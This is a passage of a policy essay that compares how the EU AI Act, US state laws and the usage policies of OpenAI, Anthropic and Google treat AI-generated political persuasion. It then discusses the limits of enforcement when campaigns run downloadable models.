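Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its main ban on manipulation applies only if a case meets all of these conditions:

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
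3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group.

A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It has the same requirement of significant harm.

The fourth condition, significant harm, is the hardest for a political message to meet. Suppose a letter in a child's voice makes a father feel so guilty that he votes for a party he would otherwise have rejected. That might satisfy the first three conditions, although it is difficult to prove what he would have done. But the Act's preamble describes significant harm mainly in terms of physical or psychological health and financial interests, and one vote for a carbon tax rarely has a serious effect on any of them. If the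 tax itself counted as the harm, a regulator would have to decide whether it was bad policy, which the election is meant to decide.

Some messages could still break the ban. A letter written as if by a dead child might cause a parent severe psychological harm. A fake video of 2050 might lead viewers to attack members of the group it blames. A regulator can identify either harm without taking a side on the policy.

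The Act also treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, except for tools that only help a campaign organise itself. Makers of these high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These rules fit campaign chatbots better than Article 5 does, but they now apply only from December 2027 and may not cover a letter about a bill that parliament will decide.

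American law focuses on advertisements. At least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

### What AI companies allow

OpenAI has the strictest rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and any use that manipulates or deceives people. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Campaigns may use the models to do research, write internal memos and draft speeches that a person will give. They may not use the models to write individual messages to voters, even if a person reviews every one, or to run public chatbots like those that texted voters in the midterms.

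A letter in favour of a carbon tax would break OpenAI's rule against campaigning if the tax were on the ballot. If parliament were deciding, the letter wouldn't count as campaigning under OpenAI's definition, but it might count as lobbying. OpenAI can also approve exceptions for particular partners. If it approved one for a government's public messaging, the government's critics might not get the same permission.

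Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, allows political campaigning but restricts its methods. It prohibits hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, sending voters large numbers of automated messages that conceal their AI origin, and spreading misleading information about policies. The claim in Pat's letter that temperatures exceeded the worst projections would probably break the last of these rules. The policy also prohibits products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing decisions. This wording is close to that of Article 5 but does not require significant harm, so it could cover many more political messages.

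A party could therefore use Claude to write a different letter for each parent, if the letters were accurate and disclosed both the party's role and the use of AI. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also allows the company to tailor the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. Like OpenAI's exceptions, such contracts could give a ministry terms that its opponents can't get.

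Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (last changed December 2024) has no rule against political persuasion. When the purpose is to deceive, it prohibits impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off AI content as purely human work. Google separately requires election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content. The policy accepts the good-cause defence by allowing exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms. The ministry and its opponents could both appeal to this exception, and Google would decide between them.

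| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest letter to all voters for a ballot measure | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| A different letter for each voter | Prohibited, even with human review | Allowed if open about sponsor and AI | No specific rule |
| Public campaign chatbot | Prohibited | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI | No specific rule |
| Possible exceptions | Approved partners | Some government customers | Public benefit, among others |

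These policies bind customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the version of 29 October 2026 reorganises the guidance around five values, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the change probably matters little for political persuasion. OpenAI's usage policies still restrict campaigns more tightly than the Model Spec does.

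Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs the model to give different political viewpoints equal depth and rigour, and not to manipulate the people it talks to. It also distinguishes Claude's own statements from persuasive writing that a user requests, so Claude can draft a one-sided letter without being dishonest. When Anthropic tested its election safeguards in April, it included requests to create campaign content among the legitimate ones that Claude should help with.

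### Enforcement and downloadable models

Rules in a usage policy work only if the company can detect violations. Fortune (2025) reported a dispute over whether OpenAI could rely on its terms of service to control malicious persuasion. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to give deception a lower priority as models became more persuasive. An AI safety researcher replied that terms of service were a reasonable tool because the risk is hard to measure before release.

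Anthropic found that requests violating its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, or about five in 250,000. But the analysis covers the consumer app, and a texting firm would more likely connect Claude to its own software. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes large violations in which state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

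Campaigns can also avoid these policies by running a model on their own computers. Anyone can download the weights of some models, which are the numbers that determine how a model responds. The developer then can't see the messages or close the account. In January 2024, OpenAI cut off the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. The group planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. By 2026, campaigns could buy this as a service. The head of one platform that lets clients run their own models told Javaid that many of those clients were running for office.

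A strict company policy may therefore stop mainly the campaigns that follow rules, while others switch to a model without such a policy. It still has some value, because it keeps careless or dishonest senders from using the most capable models and makes abuse harder. But the law should impose the most important duties, such as naming the sponsor, publishing the different versions of a message and not misusing personal records, on whoever sends the message, whichever model wrote it.
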